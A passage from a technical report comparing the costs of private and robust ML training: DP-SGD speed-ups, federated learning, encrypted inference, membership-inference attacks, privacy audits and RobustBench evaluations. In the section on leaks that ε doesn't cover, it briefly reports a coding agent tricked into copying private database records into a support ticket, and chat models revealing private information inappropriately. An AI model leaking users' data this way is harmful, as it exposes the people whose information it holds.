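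A failed configuration is a better explanation, because the model had learned nothing useful. Random guessing among the Alzheimer's task's four possible answers would be right about 25% of the time. The model's correlation score was zero and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.03. A model that gave every patient the same diagnosis, and was right for the 13% who had it, would get exactly these scores.

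The likely cause is that three participants are far too few for this kind of noise. In the 24-times run, the server clipped each organisation's update and added noise. With a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and 11.7 million parameters, the usual formula gives a noise length of about 1,140, while the average update can't be longer than 1. With 3,000 participants, the noise length would be about 1.1. The run also had only five rounds, so almost none of the noise could cancel out.

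There are also working examples of the combination. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) describes groups of 20 to 100 hospitals that use federated learning with ε of about 1 to 3, in close to the time centralised training would take. It also cites Google's phone keyboard, which trains across millions of devices with ε below 10. Obiefuna and colleagues acknowledge that three participants may not represent large deployments, but their results don't support a general incompatibility.

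The 24-times figure isn't a reliable measure of time either. Another version of federated learning with differential privacy also ended at 13% accuracy but took 211 seconds, less than half as long as ordinary training. Differential privacy without federated learning reached 57% in 507 seconds, also faster than ordinary training. The study stopped a run when accuracy had not improved for seven epochs, so some of these times may mostly reflect when a model stopped improving.

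The published "overhead factors" mix two different measures. Dividing the study's own times and energy readings by those for ordinary training gives:

| Configuration | Published factor | Time ratio | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, brain scans | 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Federated with encrypted averaging, brain scans | 1.6 | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| Federated with differential privacy, brain scans | 24.0 | 24.2 | 28.2 |
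| Federated with differential privacy, skin lesions | 9.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

The 24.0 is a ratio of times, while the other three are ratios of energy. At least one of the energy or carbon readings must be wrong, because the failed run on brain scans supposedly used 28 times as much energy as ordinary training but caused only about six times the emissions on the same type of cloud machine.

### Faster private training

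Most faster versions of DP-SGD avoid storing a separate gradient for each example. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), clipping these gradients is the most time-consuming part of the method. But clipping requires only the length of each gradient, and there is a shortcut for finding it. For the simple layer described earlier:

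‖aᵢgᵢᵀ‖ = ‖aᵢ‖ · ‖gᵢ‖

If the layer has 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the full gradient contains about 4.2 million numbers, but the chip can find its length from just 4,096. This technique is called ghost clipping, and it works in three steps:

1. Run a backward pass and use the shortcut to find the length nᵢ of each example's gradient.
2. Multiply each example's loss by C/nᵢ if nᵢ is greater than C, and otherwise leave it alone.
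3. Run a second backward pass on the adjusted losses. The ordinary matrix multiplication now gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

A refinement called book-keeping saves intermediate results from the first backward pass so the chip doesn't need a second. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that techniques like these roughly halved the slowdown from DP-SGD on ViT-Base. Ghost clipping also let the GPU process 257 images at a time, almost as many as ordinary training.

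Ghost clipping is less useful for long texts. A layer in a language model processes every token, so an example's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. Ghost clipping has to compare every token with every other token, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it stores about 34 million numbers per example for each layer, about twice as many as the 17 million or so in the gradient of the largest layer in Llama 3.2 1B.

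Ullah and colleagues estimate the lengths instead, using 32 random projections (random mixtures of the gradient's entries). This reduced peak memory by 15% to 40%, depending on the layer. These savings are for single layers, and a whole training run would save less. An estimate can be too low and leave a gradient longer than C, so the method needs slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.07 to 4.35.

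Wang and colleagues reduce memory traffic instead. Their method, FlashDP, uses a fused kernel, which combines several small GPU programs into one, to compute, measure and clip gradients while they are still in the GPU's fast memory. To do this, FlashDP clips each layer's gradient separately, whereas standard DP-SGD must compute the length of the whole model's gradient before clipping any part of it. Separate clipping can still give a valid privacy guarantee, but it is a different training procedure, so a benchmark's organizers would have to decide whether to allow it.

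Google's library for the JAX framework takes a third approach. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, compute separate gradients for small groups of examples and tune the size of the groups. They tested it on a consumer GPU, the RTX 3060. Converting the published speeds to relative training times gives:

| Method | Model | Time relative to ordinary training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
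| Opacus | ResNets | 4 to 8 times | Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues |
| Opacus | Other convolutional networks | 5.6 to 10.5 times | McKenna and colleagues |
| JAX-Privacy | Other convolutional networks | 2.0 to 2.4 times | McKenna and colleagues |
| JAX-Privacy | Transformers | 1.3 to 1.6 times | McKenna and colleagues |
| Opacus | GPT-2 | 1.4 to 3.1 times | Wang and colleagues |
| Ghost clipping | GPT-2 | 1.5 to 5.0 times | Wang and colleagues |
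| Book-keeping | GPT-2 | 1.4 to 1.9 times | Wang and colleagues |
| FlashDP | GPT-2 | 1.1 to 1.6 times | Wang and colleagues |
| FlashDP | Llama 13B | 1.1 times | Wang and colleagues |

All the GPT-2 results come from clipping each layer separately. Ghost clipping was often slower than Opacus on GPT-2, probably because the texts were 1,024 tokens long. With the best software, private training of a language model takes about 10% to 60% longer than ordinary training. Private training of convolutional networks, the type in the trust tax study, still takes at least twice as long as ordinary training.

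These ratios also depend on the software used for ordinary training. In the test by McKenna and colleagues, private training of small and medium transformers in JAX was slightly faster than ordinary training in PyTorch. A company could make its privacy overhead look small by comparing its private training with ordinary training in slow software.

### Shortcuts that weaken the guarantee

Some implementations save time by skipping Poisson sampling, the random choice of records that the usual calculation of ε assumes. Poisson sampling makes the batch size vary from step to step, and JAX has to recompile the program for each new size, which is slow. Many developers therefore shuffle the data and use batches of equal size, but report ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, so the real privacy guarantee can be much weaker than the reported ε implies.

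Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues kept both the speed and the privacy guarantee with a program that always processes full groups of examples, then discards the gradients of any that the random draw didn't select. On ViT-Base, it took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary training in PyTorch.

Errors of this kind are hard to notice. McKenna and colleagues point out that most bugs make a model train badly, but a bug in the privacy code often makes it train better, because the model gets less noise or clipping than it should. Such an error would help a submission pass MLPerf's accuracy check. If MLPerf timed private training, its reviewers would also have to check how each submitter sampled the data.

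Shorter number formats raise a similar concern. On an A100, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues sped up private training with TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits, and accuracy barely changed. But the proof behind differential privacy assumes noise with unlimited precision, and rounding can open small gaps in the guarantee. The researchers don't establish how much TF32 widens those gaps.

### Larger clusters and specialised chips

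Private training scales better across many GPUs than ordinary training. On 80 V100s, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues got 69.2% of the ideal speed-up with Opacus and 53.3% with ordinary training. GPUs exchange gradients after each step, and ordinary training finishes each step sooner, so it puts more load on the network. If private training took three times as long as ordinary training on one GPU, at these rates it would take about 2.3 times as long on 80. Tests on a single GPU, like the trust tax study, may therefore overstate the slowdown on the large systems that companies enter in MLPerf.

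Newer chips may also help. Moving from a V100 to an A100 made Opacus 1.46 times as fast, compared with an average of 1.3 times across the methods tested. Kandakatla suggests building circuits that clip and add up gradients inside the chip. DiVa, an accelerator designed for DP-SGD in 2022, was 2.6 times as energy-efficient as a conventional design for matrix multiplication. Since then, software has achieved similar gains on ordinary GPUs, which weakens the case for a special chip.

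### Faster adversarial training

Adversarial training takes much less compute with fewer search steps. Using a single step requires two forward and backward passes instead of eleven, so training takes about twice as long as standard training. But the model may learn to resist only that one-step attack. Its robustness to longer searches can collapse partway through training, even while it still does well against the one-step attack.

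Another method, "free" adversarial training, uses each backward pass both to update the model and to improve the attack. It repeats this several times on each batch but runs proportionally fewer epochs, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Ali Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, reported that it was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. Kandakatla lists it among the methods the trust tax study didn't try.

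Combining DP-SGD with PGD adversarial training should add less overhead than multiplying their separate overheads would suggest. The PGD search uses gradients for the inputs, which are already separate for each example, so only the final update needs DP-SGD. If a DP-SGD step is equivalent to 3.55 ordinary steps, a combined step is equivalent to about 10 for the search plus 3.55 for the update, or 13.6, instead of 11 × 3.55, or 39. This is only an estimate, because the trust tax study tested each protection separately.

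Robustness to malicious participants is much harder to combine with privacy. In federated learning, a dishonest participant can send a harmful update, and the noise added for privacy makes such updates harder to spot. Allouah and colleagues describe a defence that works well in theory, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a model with 11 million parameters, it needs more than 10²¹ operations each time the server combines the updates.

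### Confidential computing and encrypted inference

Unlike DP-SGD, confidential computing hides the training data from the company that owns the machine. It uses hardware that blocks the owner's access and can prove which program ran. On NVIDIA's H100 GPU, data travels to the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts it before calculating. The arithmetic therefore runs at full speed, and most of the delay comes from moving data in and out.

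In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured this delay on an H100 running language models. It was below 7% for typical queries and close to zero for the largest model and long texts. A prompt is a few kilobytes, but the model may need trillions of calculations to answer it, so the transfer takes up little of the total time. Tasks that move more data for each calculation, such as training a small model on images, could slow down more.

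Older GPUs don't have this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using trusted hardware to verify private training on them. Such verification could also give benchmark reviewers evidence that a submitter ran DP-SGD with the settings it reported.

Cryptography can protect data without trusted hardware. The encrypted averaging in the *PrivacyBench* table lets a server add up updates from several organisations without seeing any individual update. Obiefuna and colleagues report that its overhead is typically less than 10% on top of federated learning. In three of their four tests, it added 1% to 7% to the time, but in the fourth, ResNet-18 on brain scans, it added 53%. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by one point.

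Encrypting the whole calculation is far slower. In encrypted inference, a user gets an answer from a model without revealing the question to the servers that run it. Additions and multiplications are fairly practical on encrypted data, but language models also use functions such as exponentials, which the servers have to approximate or compute by exchanging many messages. In 2023, the PUMA system took about five minutes to produce one token with a Llama model of 7 billion parameters. An ordinary GPU can produce dozens of tokens per second with a model of that size, so encryption made inference roughly ten thousand times slower. Newer systems are faster, but encrypted inference is still too slow for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

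## Measuring privacy leakage in comparable terms

Two companies can compare the overhead of private training only if their finished models are equally private. They can judge this by a proof or by an attack. For a model trained with DP-SGD, a proof gives an upper bound on the true ε. An attack on the model gives a lower bound on leakage, because whatever the attacker learned did leak, but a better attacker might have learned more.

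In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proved that an image classifier's ε was at most 4 and used an attack to show that it was at least 1.8. Suppose another company's model has a proven limit of 8, and an attack shows that its ε is at least 1. The two ranges overlap, so the proofs and attacks don't establish which model leaks more. A model trained without differential privacy has no proven upper limit on ε, even if every attack on it so far has failed.

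### What a given ε allows an attacker to do

A membership attack has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of training records it correctly identifies, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of other records it wrongly labels as training records. Differential privacy limits the first in terms of the second:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This is the definition of differential privacy with S as the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients' scans, the attacker accepts an FPR of 0.1%, and δ is negligible. At ε = 2, the TPR is at most e² × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, so the attacker can expect to identify at most 74 of the patients.

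At ε = 8 the same formula gives 298%, which is no limit at all. A companion bound comes from applying the definition to the answer "not a member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

For ε = 8, this bound allows a true positive rate of up to 1 − 0.999/2,981, or about 99.97%. The attacker could identify all but three or four of the 10,000 patients.

However, these are limits for the worst algorithm with that ε, and DP-SGD usually does better. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, describe a fuller way to state a guarantee, the trade-off function, which gives the attacker's lowest possible rate of missed members at every FPR. For Gaussian noise, the function depends on a single number μ, which is larger when there is less noise:

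TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise over many steps, so its trade-off function is often close to this one. The table uses the μ that matches each ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from ε alone | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
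| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% |

A company that publishes only "ε = 8" may therefore be understating its protection by a wide margin.

### When two values of ε are comparable

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), the draft of SP 800-226 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It notes that many real systems have used values up to 20, and that values near the top of that range don't always give meaningful privacy. NIST released an expanded and more precisely worded final version in March 2025.

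Before comparing two values of ε, a buyer should check that δ is the same. Many calculations first produce a guarantee in another form and then convert it. One such form, zero-concentrated differential privacy, has a single parameter ρ, and a standard conversion is:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

In Near and Darais's example, ρ = 0.1 converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the value they recommend for most conversions, the formula gives ε of about 2.25. All three pairs describe the same protection. The draft advises publishing the original parameters too, so that others can redo the conversion with a different δ.

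The unit of privacy matters at least as much. A guarantee may protect one example or everything that one person contributed. The draft gives the example of a customer who bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a shop sold in October. Protection for single purchases hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but an attacker might still work out that they bought more than 200. In the hospital's case, if a patient has four scans in the training data and the model has ε = 2 for each scan, the general rule for groups of records gives the patient a weaker guarantee of ε = 8 and multiplies δ by about 1,600. The hospital could limit the number of scans per patient and calculate the guarantee for whole patients, but it would then need more noise to reach the same ε.

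Neighbouring datasets, the pairs that differential privacy has to make hard to tell apart, also have two common definitions. One definition allows adding or removing a record, and the other allows replacing one record with another. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that replacing a record amounts to deleting it and adding a new one. A guarantee of ε = 4 for adding or removing a record therefore becomes ε = 8 for replacing one. In DP-SGD, adding a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, while replacing one can change it by 2C.

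The accounting method, which adds up the privacy loss over all training steps, can make an even larger difference. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each with ε = 0.1. Simple addition gives 100. Converting each step to ρ = 0.005, adding those up and converting back gives about 20 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both are valid upper limits, so a company could cut its published ε by four-fifths without retraining the model. Neither total is valid if the software samples records or generates noise incorrectly.

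Finally, a buyer needs to know whether the developer started from a model trained on public data, since the ε of private fine-tuning doesn't cover that earlier training. A model trained from scratch at ε = 2 protects all its training data but is usually much less accurate than one fine-tuned at ε = 2.

If all five of these match, the smaller ε is the stronger guarantee. Steinke and colleagues cite research showing that the standard analysis of DP-SGD is tight for the attacker it assumes, who sees every training step and can choose the worst possible record. Most real attackers see only the finished model, and a smaller ε may not mean that they succeed less often.

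### Membership inference with shadow models

The simple loss attack, which labels low-loss records as members, works poorly because some records are easy for any model. A model may have a lower loss on a clear cat photo it has never seen than on a blurry one it trained on.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which measures how each record affects models like the target. It works as follows:

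1. Train many "shadow models" with the same design as the target on random halves of the available data, so that each record is in the training set of half of them.
2. Get each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
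4. Get the target model's confidence and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second.
5. Answer "member" if this ratio is above a threshold, which sets the FPR.

Suppose the target is 97% confident about two scans, which converts to about 3.5. One scan shows a rare tumour. Shadow models that trained on it average 4 and the rest average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. That value is about 19 times as likely from a model that trained on the scan. The other scan shows an ordinary healthy kidney, for which the two averages are 3.6 and 3.4. The ratio is almost 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The simple loss attack couldn't distinguish these cases, because the target's loss is the same on both scans.

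Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for the CIFAR-10 photos. Each model took about six minutes to train, so training all of them took roughly 26 hours. They used 64 for the larger ImageNet dataset. The same shadow models work for every record, so testing 10,000 records takes hardly more computation than testing one.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong score

Two attacks on a dataset of 100,000 people can have the same average accuracy even though only one does anyone real harm. The harmful attack identifies 100 people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Carlini and colleagues use a comparison like this to argue for reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR).

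In their CIFAR-10 results, the simple loss attack was right 59.4% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, but it identified essentially no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.8%, yet it identified 8.4% of members at that false positive rate. That is slightly more than the 7.7% limit for Gaussian noise at ε = 8, so a guarantee of that strength only just rules out LiRA's average result against an unprotected model.

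A low FPR doesn't always make an attacker's "member" answers reliable. If half of the records an attacker checks are members, a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1% mean that about 99% of the "member" answers are right. If only 1% of the records are members, 46% of those answers are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell when members made up a smaller share of the records, especially on models whose developers had taken standard steps against overfitting. It concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's effectiveness and that LiRA is better for ranking records by risk than for picking out a few definite members.

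The TPR at a low FPR is also a noisy measurement. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means only 25 false alarms, and chance alone could easily make that 20 or 30. A benchmark would need many test records or several target models to distinguish small differences between submissions from noise.

### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

The two inequalities also work in reverse. If an attack has a certain TPR and FPR, ε must be large enough to allow them. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) combines both into one estimate:

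ε ≥ max{0, ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR))}

To avoid mistaking luck for leakage, the tester replaces each measured rate with a cautious estimate from its confidence interval.

LiRA's CIFAR-10 result gives a lower limit on ε of ln(8.4/0.1), or about 4.4, before allowing for sampling error. Carlini and colleagues also report a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%, which gives about 7.7. Both limits can be correct, since the model had no differential privacy and therefore no upper limit on its true ε. But two companies that chose different FPRs would publish very different numbers for the same model.

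A privacy audit uses this method to check a claimed guarantee. If the audit shows ε ≥ 5 for a model with a proven limit of 3, the proof or the software has an error. Auditors traditionally plant an unusual record, called a canary, and train the model hundreds of times with and without it. If one private run took an hour, 500 runs would take about three weeks on the same machine.

Steinke and colleagues need only one run because they plant many canaries at once:

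1. Choose a set of canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the canaries with the strongest scores were included and those with the weakest were left out, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and find the smallest ε that could plausibly allow so many.

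The membership game's limit on the probability of a correct guess, e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ is zero, applies to each canary. Suppose a tester gets 190 of 200 guesses right. If the true success rate were exactly 95%, ε would be at least 2.9, but after allowing for luck, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 2.4. Even 200 correct guesses out of 200 would show only that ε is at least 4.2. To show an ε of 8, the tester would need about 8,900 guesses, all correct. A small audit therefore can't reveal a large ε, however much the model leaks.

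Planting canaries can also reduce a model's accuracy, though the loss was less than 5% in the test by Steinke and colleagues. Even a small part of that loss could make a model miss an MLPerf quality target, so a submitter might need a separate run for the audit.

The choice of audit can change the result more than the choice of machine would. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three one-run audits of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave a lower bound on ε of about 3.3, a later method gave 4.7, and the paper's own method gave 6.7. The paper's method keeps each canary's exact score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess, and it assumes that the scores follow normal distributions. It also needs the noisy gradients from every training step, which a company selling a finished model may not want to share.

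*Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that the quality of a one-run audit also depends heavily on which canaries the tester picks. Adding more canaries doesn't always help, because the effects of different records can interfere with each other. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* identifies this interference as the main barrier to accurate one-run audits.

A low result from a privacy audit may mean that the model is private or that the audit was weak, and a company that audits its own model for a benchmark has a reason to use a weak audit. The results of two audits are comparable only if both used the same canaries, scoring method, access to the model and confidence level.

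### Membership tests on large language models

LiRA is impractical for the largest language models because the tester has to train more models like the target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls this training the main obstacle to routine large-scale audits with attacks like LiRA. Attacks that use only the target model need less compute, but they often do no better than guessing.

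Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the problem was weak attacks or something about language models. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of the web text collection C4. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. Training the shadow models for the largest target took about 1.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

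The main measure of success was AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. LiRA scored higher than 0.5 at every model size, so membership attacks on language models can work. But under typical training conditions, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more probably wouldn't have helped.

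Repeating the training data made the attack more effective. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset, so a membership test may be more useful on MLPerf's fine-tuning tasks than on its pretraining tasks.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. A model with a low membership score may therefore still reproduce someone's address.

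Some earlier studies had reported much higher AUCs, around 0.8. They treated text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. An attack can succeed on such a test just by recognising when a text was written. Cebere and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores its training data and always gives the same output. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a classifier can separate them by vocabulary and topic, and a careless auditor would wrongly conclude that the model leaks its training data.

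Their zero-run audit corrects for this without retraining the target. It first estimates, from the text alone, how likely each text is to be a member, then counts only what the model's output adds to that estimate. The audit gave useful lower limits on leakage for an image model and a small version of GPT-2. But the correction needs members and non-members to be fairly similar, and the limits become very cautious when they aren't.

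Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, call for a standard benchmark that uses several metrics and doesn't mix results from different types of model. The proposal makes sense, but the evidence behind it is unreliable. In their comparison of four studies, they report that Hayes and colleagues split their data after training, but the split was random and made before training.

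The methods differ enormously in how much training they require:

| Method | Training beyond the model itself | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | None | A weak test of membership |
| LiRA, CIFAR-10 | 256 models, about 26 hours in total | A strong test of membership |
| LiRA, language model with 1 billion parameters | 128 models, about 1.6 × 10²² operations | A strong test, with limited success |
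| Repeated audit | Hundreds of runs | A lower limit on ε |
| One-run audit | None if the model can contain canaries, otherwise one run | A lower limit on ε, often well below the true value |
| Zero-run audit | None for the target, but the tester must estimate how members and non-members differ | A lower limit on ε, weak if the two groups differ a lot |

### Leaks that ε doesn't cover

All these methods measure what a model reveals about its training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to this and that people face more urgent risks elsewhere. They collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to sort them by the kind of leak they address:

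| Kind of leak | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training data that a model reveals | 48.4% |
| Users' chats that leak through the provider | 43.6% |
| Personal traits that a model infers, such as location from a photo | 5.8% |
| Chats and documents that leak through agents and other tools | 2.0% |
| Scattered public facts that a model gathers about one person | 0.2% |

On a sample of 50 papers, the model's labels agreed with a researcher's 96% of the time. The smallest categories contain only about 26 and 3 papers, so a few wrong labels could change those counts considerably. The period starts long before AI agents were in common use, which partly explains why so few papers cover them. The number of papers on a risk doesn't measure how much harm it causes.

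The paper's examples are more persuasive than its count. In January 2025, security researchers found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing over a million lines of logs, including users' chats. In another incident, an attacker tricked a coding agent with access to a company's database into copying private data into a support ticket, where the attacker could read it. Training the model with ε = 0.1 would not have prevented either leak, because the leaked information was not in the model's parameters.

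Mireshghallah and Li think the risk of models memorising pretraining data and leaking it word for word is overrated, especially for text that appeared only a few times, but they regard fine-tuning on users' data as a real risk. Fine-tuning is also where DP-SGD is most practical, since Ullah and colleagues lost little accuracy when they used it there.

Tests for the other kinds of leak have to examine how a model uses information it legitimately has. Many draw on contextual integrity, the theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on its sender, subject, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it is shared. For example, a patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to their doctor but not in a message to their employer. Mireshghallah and Li cite ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark in which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of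 the time. Those models are several generations old, and ConfAIde tested their judgement in chat rather than as agents with access to email and databases. MLCommons' Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy covers such agents but has no scores yet.

A rate like 39% can't be converted into an ε, so a benchmark would have to report the two separately. Differential privacy compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it, while an agent that shares a diagnosis with the wrong person may have read it during the task, not in training. The benchmark would also have to give every system the same situations and tools, because the rate depends on which situations the test includes.

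## Measuring adversarial robustness in comparable terms

A classifier's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. If it gets 60% of test images right under one attack, a stronger attack might reduce that to 50%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing the true figure is intractable in general, and that exact methods don't scale to large networks.

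Certified robustness gives a lower limit on robustness by proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter the model's answer. One simple method bounds the values each neuron could take if every pixel varied within its limit. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no attack within those limits can succeed on that image.

These ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats neurons as if they varied independently. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a certified figure can be far below the true one, especially if the developers didn't train the model for certification.

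RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers that resist attack, gives both a proven lower limit and an upper limit from attacks for one small network. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is between 32.24% and 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. However, it classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading model on the leaderboard classifies 73.71% correctly under attack, but RobustBench gives no proven lower limit for it.

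### Defences that hide gradients

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. A defence can make that gradient useless to the attacker without making the model any harder to fool, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. The rounding leaves PGD with no useful gradient, as it can in a quantized model. But an attacker who may shift each pixel by up to 8 levels can make most pixels round to a neighbouring multiple, and these 16-level jumps can still change the prediction. The attacker could find such shifts by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients, or by trying changes and observing the scores.

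A defence from 2020, k-winners-take-all, shows how large the error can be. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% with a standard set of attacks and 7.4% after restarting one of them 30 times. An attack using only the model's outputs had lowered the score by more than 10 points after the attacks using its gradients had finished. Knowing the gradients should help an attacker, so a result like this suggests that the gradients were misleading.

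Four other published defences on the leaderboard classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but no more than 1.35% under attack. An ordinary model with no defence scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. RobustBench doesn't list the reason each defence failed, so gradient masking may not explain all four failures.

### How RobustBench standardised the test

RobustBench assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. For CIFAR-10, the main threat model lets the attacker shift each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. The limit is 4 for the larger ImageNet photos. Another track limits the overall size of the change to the image, not to each pixel.

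It also restricts which defences can enter. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and produce its answer without running an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. But the rules also exclude some promising ideas, since randomness can help prove robustness.

Every model then faces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

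1. a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and raises the usual training loss
2. the same search with a different loss, which compares the model's scores for the correct class and the closest wrong one
3. a search for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class
4. Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients

The second attack deals with a simple form of gradient masking. If a developer multiplies all of a model's scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but it becomes so confident that the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero. The alternative loss is:

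loss = (z_wrong − z_correct) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_correct is the score for the correct class, z_wrong is the highest score for any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change this ratio.

Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. If Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other three have run, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

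RobustBench publishes the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that any attack has achieved. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries:

| Rank | Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 16 | WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
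| 94 | k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second entry shows why the table's scores under attack should be read as upper bounds. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that flattens small variations in a network's internal features, to the first-place network. The combined model classifies 9,360 of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack and 7,528 under AutoAttack. Under a custom attack that replaced the flattening with a smoother function when computing gradients, it classified only 7,310 correctly, and the true number could be lower still.

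Which model is ahead depends on the column used. MeanSparse leads by 1.57 points under AutoAttack but trails by 0.61 on the lowest known scores, which determine the official ranking. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls it the most robust model based on its AutoAttack score. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a MeanSparse model likewise scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under a custom attack, behind the leader's 42.66%.

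Small departures from the procedure can matter as much as these gaps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four attacks, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Kandakatla's 60.2% in the trust tax study is higher than the score of any RobustBench model of about the same size. The best of those models scores 58.50%, even after training on 100 million extra synthetic images, so Kandakatla's ten-step attack was probably too weak.

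A robustness score should also be reported with the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. A company that reports how much accuracy a robust model loses therefore has to say which ordinary model it used for comparison.

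### AttackBench and implementations of the same attack

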